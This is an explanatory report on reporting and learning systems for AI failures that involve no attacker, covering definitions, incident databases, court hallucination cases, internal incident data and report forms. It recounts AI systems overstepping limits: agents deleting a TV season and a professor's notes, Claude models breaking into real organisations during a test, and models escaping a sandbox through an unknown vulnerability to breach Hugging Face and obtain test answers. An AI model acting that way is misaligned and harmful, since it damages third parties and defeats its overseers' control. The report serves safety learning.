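# Incident reporting and learning systems for AI failures without an adversary

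## What is an AI failure without an adversary, and what is a reporting system for?

An AI failure without an adversary is harm or near harm that an AI system causes without anyone intending it or attacking the system. In October 2026, for example, an AI agent (a language model that can act on a computer as well as write text) reportedly deleted the finished cut of a Swedish reality competition show's entire upcoming season. The agent had unsupervised access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Landymore (2026) reported the same loss in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. No one has reported that the system was hacked.

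An incident reporting system is a way to collect accounts of failures like this one, find their causes, and get the fixes to people who might otherwise repeat the mistake. Aviation has worked this way for decades. Sean McGregor took aviation and nuclear power as the models for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms that he began building in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls that he started it because companies kept making the same mistakes and had no shared record of them.

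### Incident, near miss, hazard, flaw

An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a safeguard. A hazard is a condition that could plausibly lead to an incident. A flaw is a repeatable defect in a model or system, whether or not it has caused harm.

In the television case, the lost season is the incident. The agent's unsupervised access to the production server was a hazard from the day someone granted it. If the agent deletes files whenever it receives a certain kind of instruction, that would be a flaw, and every other customer's agent would have it too.

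The main bodies in the field use these words differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, reserves "incident" for harm that has occurred. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists the harms that count: injury or damage to health (mental health included), disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of labour and intellectual property law, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Financial loss to an organisation counts as harm to property, so the television company's case qualifies. The OECD classes near misses as hazards.

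The AI Incident Database draws the line elsewhere. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an *alleged* harm *or near harm* in which an AI system played a part. "Alleged" is there because the editors work from public documents and do not rule on who is right. "Near harm" is narrower than it sounds, because something outside the system has to have prevented the damage. A database "issue" is roughly a hazard: a concern not yet tied to an event. Applied to the same events, the two definitions come out like this:

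| Event | Perset and Aranda (OECD) | Atherton and McGregor (AI Incident Database) |
|---|---|---|
| An automated car hits another car | Incident | Incident |
| A robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power | Hazard | Incident (near harm) |
| A robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down | Hazard | Usually not near harm |
| A chatbot gives a wrong answer that nobody relies on | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Usually an issue or a plain product error |

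The robot that shuts itself down is a near miss in the ordinary sense. Leaving it out makes some sense for a database that depends on public documents, but excluding such events would be a bad rule inside a company. A safeguard that triggers every day is evidence of an underlying hazard, and the engineers would want to know about that hazard before the safeguard fails.

The number of incidents counted depends on the definition. In an early set of 100 records that the AI Incident Database labelled for outcome, 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear, so switching to the OECD's definition would have removed at least the 15 near misses. Of the early records labelled for intent, 72 were accidents, 24 were unclear and 4 were deliberate or expected. The share of accidents has probably fallen since, given how many records of AI-assisted fraud the database now holds.

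The word "incident" can also mislead people from aviation. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* explains that in aviation, a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an "incident", and it becomes an "accident" if it burns someone. Statutes that require reports use even narrower terms.

### Where honest failures come from

The OECD's definition covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, and these categories closely match the sources of failure without an adversary.

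Developer error covers mistakes by the organisation that builds, trains or tests the model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes a clear example. The company and its testing partner, Irregular, misunderstood each other about a test environment, which had an internet connection when it was supposed to have none. Claude models, whose prompt stated that everything was simulated, broke into the real systems of three organisations during a hacking exercise there.

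Operator error is a mistake by whoever puts the system to work, such as granting an agent more access than the job needs or acting on an answer without checking it. Model malfunction is harmful behaviour that neither the developer nor the operator chose. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes what looks like a case of it, though the claim that a coding agent deleted the files is only an allegation.

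Real incidents rarely have a single source. In an example from Atherton and McGregor's guide, a legal drafting tool fabricates an authority that ends up in a court filing. The fabrication is a malfunction, and filing it unread is operator error. If the developer sold the tool to lawyers without any check on citations, it arguably made a mistake too. Each of these is a contributing factor, a condition without which the incident would have been less likely or less severe. An investigator who stops at one will leave the others in place, and people filling in a report form will tend to pick one that puts the fault on someone else.

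### Hard cases

The definition at the top requires that no person set out to cause the harm and that no attacker exploited the system. Some events are hard to classify by these tests.

Suppose a company lets its support chatbot change account credentials, and a fraudster talks the chatbot into handing over someone's account. The theft is an attack because somebody intended the harm, so it falls outside the definition and belongs in a security report. The chatbot's permission to change credentials still falls within the definition. It was a hazard before the fraudster came along, created by an honest but careless design decision, and an innocent customer with a confusingly worded request might have triggered it. That decision belongs in the same category as the television company's server access. The OECD's definition avoids the problem by counting both intentional and unintentional misuse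 as "use". That works for measuring total harm, but a reader looking for honest errors has to separate them from the attacks.

Text from a third party can also mislead an agent. If someone planted the text to steer the agent, that is an attack, usually called prompt injection. But text often misleads by accident. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to break into happened to share its name with a real website's domain, and in four runs the model targeted the real company. Nobody at that company was trying to fool an AI. Whether a case is an attack depends on the intention of whoever wrote the text, which is often unknown when the first report arrives.

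The hardest case is a model that gets around its restrictions when no person wanted it to. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models, during an internal test of hacking ability, had found a previously unknown vulnerability in the software that isolated their environment. The models used it to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain the test's answers. Every technique they used was one an attacker would use, but no person behind it wanted Hugging Face's systems breached, so by the definition this is a failure without an adversary.

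OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' refusals and set them a task of advanced exploitation, so "nobody chose this" is arguably a bit generous. That is a reason to call OpenAI careless and to place the event nearer to developer error than to pure malfunction, but it does not make OpenAI an attacker. Anthropic made a similar argument about its own incidents, calling them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment.

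### What changes when there is no attacker

Security researchers have good reason to delay publishing vulnerabilities. Telling everyone at once helps defenders, but it also shows more attackers which targets are open. *Mind the Gap*, by Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, describes this trade-off and points out that harm-based reporting wasn't designed to handle it, because an AI incident need not involve a threat actor. None of the 29 fields in the OECD's common reporting format is for recording one.

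For honest errors, the trade-off mostly disappears. Disclosing that a machine everyone believed to be sealed had a live internet connection doesn't help attackers, and Anthropic published this cause six days after identifying the incidents. It withheld most of the transcripts, but did so to protect the organisations its models had entered. OpenAI's case was an exception because its models used a real vulnerability that other people could have exploited. OpenAI therefore reported it to the vendor, and named the product publicly only in an update a week after its first post.

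Honest errors also recur independently. When an attacker uses the same method on several targets, the victims can eventually share what they know about the common culprit. Two companies that each give an agent too much access have no such link, so neither learns from the other's mistake unless somebody writes it down. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells products for securing AI agents, which is a reason for some caution about the exact number, but the pattern fits McGregor's complaint about repeated mistakes.

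The test environments provide better evidence. Anthropic searched its own records because OpenAI had published, and found three incidents it had not known about. Days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model in its own cybersecurity testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the cause was slightly different, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Even so, three organisations had closely related problems in one summer.

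The victim of an honest error may never find out about it, so is less likely to raise the alarm than the victim of a hack. By the time Anthropic published, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without Anthropic's disclosure, the events might well have stayed unknown. A system for honest errors therefore depends on reports from the people who made them, who also have the most to lose by reporting. McGregor adds that opposing lawyers can obtain a company's written record of harms.

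All of this assumes that somebody knows there was no attacker, which is often unclear on the first day. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system, referred throughout to an attacker, and said the company had reported it to law enforcement. The company's analysts had gone through more than 17,000 logged events but still could not tell which model was responsible. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent. OpenAI disclosed the next day that the "attacker" was its own models under test.

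Hugging Face's response looks right in hindsight, since closing the hole and replacing the stolen credentials was correct whoever or whatever was responsible. An intake form should not require the reporter to decide whether there was an attacker. Bieringer and colleagues argue that security reports need fields and procedures that harm reports lack. They are probably right, but the two kinds of report can be separated after submission. Until then, the safe course is to withhold any exploitable detail.

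### From detection to a checked fix

The stages of a reporting system are detecting a failure, reporting it, sorting it by urgency, classifying it, investigating it, sharing it, fixing it, and checking the fix. Anthropic's case went through most of these stages within a few weeks, and the dates are recorded.

Detection took by far the longest. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but nobody noticed it until the review in late July, which found all three in two days. Automated monitoring helps but is not sufficient on its own. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The paper also notes that mature high-risk industries routinely watch for near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

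Next, someone has to write up the event and send the report to a person who can act on it. A report is evidence about an event, so ten articles about one crash are ten reports of one incident. Early reports can lack detail. In the European Commission's template, for instance, the first report covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and the definitive root cause goes in a final report.

Triage means discarding false alarms and deciding what needs urgent attention. Anthropic rightly halted all its cyber evaluations on the day the review began, well before it understood what had happened. Classification, which labels events so that people can count and compare them, can take longer. It also raises unsettled questions, such as whether the same failure in a hundred deployments is one incident or a hundred.

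Investigators then reconstruct the sequence of events and look for contributing factors. They need technical logs and organisational records of who approved the set-up and which safeguards people believed were in place. If nobody kept those records at the time, investigators usually can't get much further.

Sharing information about a failure serves two audiences. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July because their systems might still be exposed, then published on 30 July for others who might be running a similar test. It also announced fixes, including wider monitoring of test transcripts and more rigorous checks on vendors.

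Tired people skip the stage of checking the work. Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent to examine 141,006 test runs. In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside reviewer, Anthropic found that the search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including a fourth incident from January 2026. The search had failed rather than the repair, but if Anthropic had closed the case on 30 July, it would have continued to believe that the problems began in April.

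### Learning and accountability

People want a reporting system to serve two goals, learning and accountability. Learning means finding out why a failure happened so that it doesn't happen again, at the same firm or any other. Accountability means establishing who answers for the harm and making them put it right or pay. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the policy goal as one of seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. Others include who files reports, whether reporting is compulsory and whether reporters stay anonymous. Many of these choices depend on the goal. Anonymity, for example, helps learning but hinders accountability. Sidhu and colleagues still list the purpose of incident reports as an open problem.

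The summer's incidents show how the two goals can diverge. For learning, the disclosures went about as well as anyone could hope. One company published, which led a competitor to check its own records and publish too. The competitor cited a "blameless postmortem culture", in which reviewers ask how the system let an error through instead of whom to punish. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered the regulators' first move in October. The European Commission's AI Office had judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered to be insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests for information, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies to these events. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes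 loom* (2026) reported that full investigations looked close by early December, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

The Commission had reasons to intervene. Real organisations had intruders in their systems, and lessons learned at Anthropic don't help them. A voluntary disclosure also contains only what the company chose to include, and a regulator is entitled to ask about the rest. "Blameless" describes how a firm treats the engineer who misconfigured a machine, and the firm can still be held accountable by others.

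Still, the threat of fines can make it harder to learn from failures. Two companies published things that outsiders might never have discovered, and within months both faced possible fines over them. The next laboratory to find something similar in its logs will consider that risk when it decides how much to publish.

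## Where do reports of AI failures come from today, and what do they miss?

Companies rarely publish their own failures the way OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2026. Most public records of AI failures begin with a news article, which an editor or a program then files in one of a few collections. These collections have grown quickly, but they miss events that nobody writes about publicly. Court decisions and companies' internal logs record some of these events, and a new reporting form, FLARE-AI, is meant to collect more of them.

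### The public collections

The AI Incident Database relies on people at every stage. Anyone can submit a source through a web form. An editor checks the text against the original, files it as a report, and searches existing records for the same event. The editor adds the report to the matching record or, if there is none, can open a new incident, but only for a specific event with an identifiable AI system. Atherton and McGregor also tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

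Atherton and McGregor prefer to source an incident to a public document that directly establishes it, such as a court filing or a recall notice, but they accept a social media post if nothing better exists. In mid-November 2026, the newest records on the AI Incident Database included a notice from the Japanese city of Toyooka, where a self-driving bus had hit a stone wall on the first day of a passenger trial. Another came from the research organisation Epoch AI, which reported that AI agents run by a safety-testing firm had attempted exploits on Epoch AI's website.

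The database is growing faster than it did a year ago. *AI Incident Roundup* listed 101 new incidents for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025). The next roundup listed 108 (Atherton, 2026), and the one for May to July 2026 listed 148. By mid-November, incident numbers had reached 1,828, about 210 higher than at the end of July. Atherton warns against using clusters of new records to measure how often harm occurs, because they partly reflect what the editors chose to research. Some new records also cover older events. The reported failure of Google's earthquake alerts to send urgent warnings to millions of people in Turkey happened in February 2023 but was added in mid-2026.

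The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automates the whole routine, and OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor retrieves the events that concern AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, using a summary of each.
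3. The models then classify the individual articles, and the majority wins. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and labels from three articles, which the software picks from highly ranked outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

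In November 2026, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 entries, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. The monitor's methodology gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards found each day, around 10 in one place and 30 in another.

Most of these entries are probably not AI failures in the sense used here. Of 17 consecutive entries dated 9 and 10 November, only about four describe a failure without an adversary. In one, Claude deleted a year's worth of a law professor's lecture notes during a routine edit, though the professor got them back. In another, an employee of South Korea's procurement service uploaded photos of 189 committee members to ChatGPT. Several of the rest describe fraud, and some are hard to see as events. The entries that the software labelled as hazards include Norway's restrictions on new data centres, a forecast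 of job losses in Germany, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components.

The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from the public. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Fails, What's Next* that it holds over 2,000 incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its definition of an incident covers potential as well as actual harm, but only if the event "becomes public". The counts from the three collections can't be added to get a total, because the same event can appear in each.

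The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to label reports from the AI Incident Database and collects no reports of its own. About half of the incidents are labelled "intentional", according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. The early sample described above was labelled by a different method, but the share of accidents has evidently fallen a long way since then. Researchers who want to study honest errors now have to filter out a large part of the database.

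MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight language models with expert reviewers. The group considers the tracker's automated labels to match expert consensus about as well as two human experts match each other, but still advises readers to treat the tracker's patterns as indicative.

### What the news leaves out

The Federation of American Scientists thinks the incidents that reach these collections through the media are probably a small fraction of the total. The exact fraction is hard to estimate. The missing events are not a random sample, and some kinds of failure almost never appear in the collections.

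Near misses are the most obvious gap, because the press seldom reports a failure that had no consequences. A lawyer who catches an invented case in a draft and deletes it has seen the same malfunction as one who files it, but only the filing makes the news. The AI Incident Database would normally exclude the caught error too, because its rules leave out mistakes that stay within testing or private drafts. The OECD's hazard category allows for near misses, but the press reports that fill it are mostly warnings and forecasts, at least judging by those two days in November.

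Harm spread thinly over many people is also easy to miss. In July 2026 Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. Banned users at least know about the ban and can complain, but a job applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly scores low just doesn't get an interview and has no reason to suspect software. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the companies running a system may be unable to detect diffuse effects, which leaves detection entirely to the people affected. Even a good statistical study may not help, because the AI Incident Database classifies an aggregate pattern without identifiable events as an "issue", not an incident. This rule keeps the records tidy but makes it harder to log small, widespread harms as incidents.

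News reports are also weak on causes. Toyooka's notice gives the time of the bus crash to the minute but lists the cause as unknown. That was reasonable on the day, but the record will improve only if the city publishes its findings and somebody adds them. The OECD is unlikely to make such corrections because it writes each summary once, when the event enters the monitor, and collects further articles for only four days. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* correctly mentions misconfigured test environments, but it dates the events between April and July 2026, which leaves out the January incident that Anthropic found in August. It also gives the AI system's task as "event/anomaly detection", although Claude was trying to break into computers.

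The press often covers what happens after an AI failure. Popchanovska and colleagues took 9,705 entries from the three collections, with one media article for each, and were able to classify the responses in 6,893. More than three quarters of those mentioned at least one restriction, legal action, financial measure or denial. But the researchers acknowledge that a reported response may be only an announcement. One article is also weak evidence that anyone fixed the problem.

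Coverage varies by place and language too. In 2026 Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, went through the local press, and worked backwards. This search produced 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July, although Kosovo has fewer than two million people. Most of the 15 are deliberate fakes, but there is no reason to think that honest errors in Kosovo had been any more visible abroad. Automated reading probably covers more places and languages. The OECD's entries for those two November days include events in Serbia, Turkey, Bulgaria and South Korea.

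Reports of AI failures include few from testing and training. Only 2% of the incidents in the MIT tracker happened before deployment. Outsiders rarely see a test go wrong, and they learned of the one that targeted Epoch AI because that organisation writes about AI professionally.

Finally, media attention changes over time. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes and finds that some are receiving a shrinking share of coverage. A count of news stories cannot show whether those problems are becoming rarer or journalists are losing interest in them.

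### Invented citations in court

Filing a precedent that a language model invented is an operator error with an unusually good public record. The opposing side or the judge will often look up the precedent and find nothing, and the judge then has to address it in a written decision. Judge Linda Kevins of New York, quoted in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), complained that these errors waste the time and money of the court and the other party, and said they may also damage the reputation of judges named as having written the bogus opinions.

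Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects these decisions in *AI Hallucination Cases*, with help from readers who send in cases. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is normally not enough, though he makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

The list had about 160 cases in July 2025 and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, according to Vaquill, a legal data company that analysed the public download. It has grown by about five cases a day since May. The list covers one narrow error, but it is now longer than the AI Incident Database, which covers every kind of AI harm in every sector. That database added fewer than two incidents a day from May to July, and only 19 of its new incidents in those three months fell into the group that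 includes fabricated citations.

Lawyers' mistakes are probably reported more often because courts make them easier to catch and record, not because lawyers are much more careless than everyone else. In court, an opponent has a motive to check, anyone can verify the error in minutes, and an official must explain the outcome in writing. An accountant or a doctor who relies on an invented fact usually faces none of these conditions, so the same mistakes may well be just as common in their work but go unrecorded.

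Charlotin's list gives a good idea of who gets caught. In Vaquill's analysis, 885 of the 1,492 American entries involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Some decisions contain only a warning rather than a punishment. Vaquill counted 116 professional sanctions among the lawyers' entries.

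The list has much less information about causes. In 466 of the 587 entries for lawyers, the AI tool is listed as "Implied" or "Unidentified", so a developer could not use the list to find out how often its own product was responsible. When the list had 1,600 cases in June 2026, 85% of them were from the United States, Canada and Australia.

We also can't calculate an error rate from the list, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools built to look up real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Error rates in everyday work may differ from those on test questions, but if they are anywhere near that level, a couple of thousand cases worldwide must be a small fraction of the hallucinations these tools produced.

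A public record also doesn't teach people by itself. The first widely publicised case, in 2023, ended with a $5,000 penalty for two New York lawyers and their firm. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about Charlotin's list, Willison (2025) recalls having "naively assumed" that the story would spread far enough to keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. The story did spread, but the number of cases kept growing. Some of the increase must come from wider use of AI and more alert judges, but the warning plainly did not reach everyone, or did not change what they did.

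### What companies see from the inside

Companies hold the best information about the causes of failures. McGregor observes that many firms avoid the word "incident" for legal reasons but collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes. Outsiders almost never see them. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which covers Microsoft's cloud services, is a rare exception and the source of the 38.3% figure mentioned earlier.

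Chen and colleagues used Microsoft's internal incident system, in which engineers record what went wrong, their discussions and the fix. They selected hundreds of thousands of mitigated or resolved incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 that belonged to a generative AI service or had a word such as "GPT" in the title. They drew an equally large set from other cloud services for comparison. They could not publish exact counts because of company policy, and they report times only in normalised units.

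| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors reported | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Distinct monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate (normalised) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The automated monitors for AI services missed more failures and raised more false alarms than those for other services. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to immaturity, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many monitors were adapted from tools built for other software. Some of the difference may have disappeared since February 2024. But part of the problem looks harder to fix. A monitor can easily detect that a server has stopped responding, but a bad answer delivered promptly registers as normal. Chen and colleagues note that users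 often identify these failures.

For symptoms and causes, Chen and colleagues read a smaller set of severe incidents by hand. Two of them labelled the cases independently and reached near-perfect agreement (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was between 0.89 and 0.93). Invalid output accounted for 14.5% of the incidents, and the rest were slow or failing services and failed deployments. The causes were mundane:

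| Root cause | Share of severe incidents |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as worn-out hardware | 27.2% |
| Configuration | 24.5% |
| Bugs in code | 21.5% |
| Incorrect use by customers | 14.1% |
| Mistakes in operation, such as using expired credentials | 12.7% |

Faulty graphics processors have sometimes made a model produce gibberish. A user or journalist would naturally have blamed the model. Incident collections based on news reports cannot correct this kind of mistake, because the evidence is in a hardware log.

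The study covers only one company, and its lead authors did the work as interns there. Most of its incidents are service interruptions, which the AI Incident Database would exclude unless they had serious consequences, so the difference between "hundreds of thousands" and 1,828 is not a measure of under-reporting. The 38.3% is a share of detected incidents, so it leaves out bad answers that neither the monitors nor the users noticed.

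### One form for many recipients

People who notice a failure can also report it directly to the developer, if they can find out how. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that the developers' reporting channels existed. Only three of the 12 systems, including the AI Incident Database, accept anonymous reports. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and most identify the model only by name, although developers also need the version, how the user accessed it and the location.

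A more serious problem for honest errors is that three of the four developer forms in the comparison (Anthropic's, Google's and one of OpenAI's two) accept only vulnerabilities, a term from computer security. OpenAI's other form takes safety incidents. A customer whose agent deleted the wrong folder hasn't found a vulnerability in the usual sense, and may well end up with ordinary customer support, where the report helps that customer but nobody else learns from it.

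FLARE-AI accepts reports of flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The second question is well chosen because it asks about possible misuse, not whether there was an attacker. A "yes" to the third stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing such material even as evidence can be a crime.

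After that, the form shows only the questions that fit the case. Six fields are compulsory, and reporters who want to give more detail can follow a longer optional path of up to 30 fields. The software turns the answers into a machine-readable file, which the reporter can download without leaving a copy on the server. It also suggests recipients based on the systems named in the report. A single submission could reach several developers, security coordinators and the AI Incident Database. Reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

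When FLARE-AI launched as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, most of its report delivery did not work yet. Anyone could fill in the form and get the file and a list of suggested recipients, but only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through it. Security researchers had tried early versions on real flaws they had already found, which helped to remove confusing terms and add missing "unknown" options. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

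If report delivery starts working, FLARE-AI could capture near misses and hazards that newspapers would not cover, and it would save people who file reports a lot of typing. It would help less with harms that victims cannot see, because someone still has to notice a failure to report it, even if the report has only six fields. It also cannot make a developer explain the cause. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

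## What should a report record, and how should failures be classified?

FLARE-AI is one of the shorter reporting forms, with six compulsory fields. A long form discourages people from reporting, but with a short one, details that nobody wrote down at the time may be lost for good. The OECD, an American research centre and the European Commission have each listed what a report should contain, and their lists differ mainly because they are meant for different reporters. Someone also has to sort the reports into categories, and careful people can disagree about which one fits.

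### Four report forms

The OECD wants its framework to work for anyone, from a government agency to a bystander. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, began with 88 possible criteria, drawn from the AI Incident Database and three of the OECD's own resources. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of these four sources and added 19 to fill gaps. Seven of the resulting 29 criteria are mandatory:

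- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system is related to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

All other criteria are optional, including the date, the country, and the system's name and version, but any country can make more of them compulsory. The criteria are meant to make reports comparable across borders.

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is written for a different reporter, a company legally required to report. Dixon and Frase examined 12 databases and documents about AI harm, along with reporting systems from transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. Their list of what to report includes items that only an insider could supply, such as the safeguards in place before the event and the developer's documentation of the system,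 the model and the training data. They suggest a shorter form for the public. They would also make reporting near misses mandatory, because a near miss differs from an incident only in its outcome and can show what prevented the harm. Reporting hazards would stay voluntary, since too many reports could overwhelm the system.

The European Commission has two templates for reporting serious incidents. *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft for systems that the law treats as high-risk, such as hiring tools. The other template is for the most capable general-purpose models and dates from November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. A guide by the law firm act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, lists nine items that developers of these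 models must report, seven of them in the first report.

| | OECD | CSET | Commission, high-risk systems | Commission, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | First known occurrence (optional) | Start and end | Start and end, detection, awareness that the event is reportable, submission | Start and end, or best estimates |
| System | Name and version (optional) | System card, model card, datasheet | Registration, serial and batch numbers, software and firmware versions | The model involved |
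| Cause | Six categories, or "other" | Technical factors and other factors, separately | Likely cause first, root causes in the final report | Chain of events first, root cause analysis later |
| Harm | Five severity levels, seven harm types | Seven harm types, seven severity factors | Eight classes, mostly from the law | The harm and who suffered it |
| Near misses | Accepted, as hazards | Compulsory | No separate box | Only as patterns connected to a serious incident |

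### What the fields are good for

The dates of a failure and its detection show how long it went unnoticed. Anthropic did not find its January 2026 incident until August. The Commission's high-risk template would capture this delay because it has separate date fields for the incident and its detection, but the OECD's single optional date field would not. The Commission also needs to know when the company realised it had to report, because the legal deadlines depend on what the company knew and when.

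The OECD sensibly leaves the system's version optional, because a pedestrian hit by an automated car can't be expected to know the software release. The Commission's high-risk template has fields for the version, which a developer can be expected to know. But it also has fields for a serial number, a batch number and the "manufacturer awareness date", which look like leftovers from a form for physical products and will be little use for a chatbot that runs on remote servers.

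CSET's choice of model cards has a different weakness. A model card describes the model as its developer released it, but many of the failures described so far came from the set-up around the model. No model card would have shown that Anthropic's test environment had a live internet connection. None of the four lists has a dedicated item for an agent's permissions and tools, which someone investigating the deleted television season would ask about first. CSET's field for existing safeguards comes closest.

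The question about causes is harder to get right because the person filling in the form often doesn't know the answer yet. The OECD makes its question about the AI system's role compulsory and offers no "unknown" option. The city of Toyooka, which did not know why its bus had hit a wall, would have had to choose "other" or guess. The Commission's high-risk template handles this better because it leaves root causes to the final report. The company must also state whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and whether the assessment is still valid. The template for general-purpose models also works in stages, but act legal points out that it has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, so a reader could mistake an early guess for a finding.

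Two of the forms also mix honest mistakes with deliberate harm. One of the OECD's six categories is "overreliance and intentional misuse". Perset and colleagues illustrate it with a physician who accepts a wrong treatment suggestion, and with someone who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent. They define the two halves separately and give the reporter space to specify, but anyone who counts only the ticked boxes will count both cases together. Dixon and Frase separate technical factors from other factors partly to distinguish intentional from unintentional harm. However, they list data poisoning, which is an attack, under technical factors, and weak governance, which usually isn't intended to cause harm, under other factors. It would be simpler to ask whether anyone appears to have intended the harm, and to accept "unknown" as an answer.

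The Commission's classes of harm largely follow the AI Act's definition of a serious incident and help determine how quickly a company must report. Dixon and Frase would record seven aspects of severity, including how long the harm lasted, how many people it reached and whether anyone can put it right. They leave combining these into a single rating to later work. Severity helps with triage, but it is a poor guide to how much people can learn from a failure. If an agent deletes two customers' files and only one customer has a backup, the losses differ greatly in severity but have the same cause.

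Governments are trying to make the forms more alike. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) says that the EU's monitoring of incidents "seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible". The lists of harms overlap a good deal, but the fields for dates and systems have little in common. Standards work at the European body ETSI and its international counterpart ISO has not settled the matter either. In 2026, Sidhu and colleagues found that the field still had no standardised way to classify AI incidents.

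### Taxonomies that ask why

A taxonomy is a fixed set of categories that lets people count and compare incidents. Sidhu and colleagues divide the main taxonomies into those that classify incidents by cause and those that classify them by harm. They see less need to agree on one taxonomy than on one definition of "incident", because a definition can create legal duties and a database can use several taxonomies at once.

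The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) is about technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, designed it for public reports, which seldom explain what went wrong inside a system. The labeller starts with what is easiest to know and works towards what is hardest:

1. Label the system's goal, which the news report nearly always makes clear.
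2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal and see which methods those systems used.
3. Use these, the report and technical knowledge to label the likely method.
4. Label the likely causes of the failure, again with the help of similar incidents.

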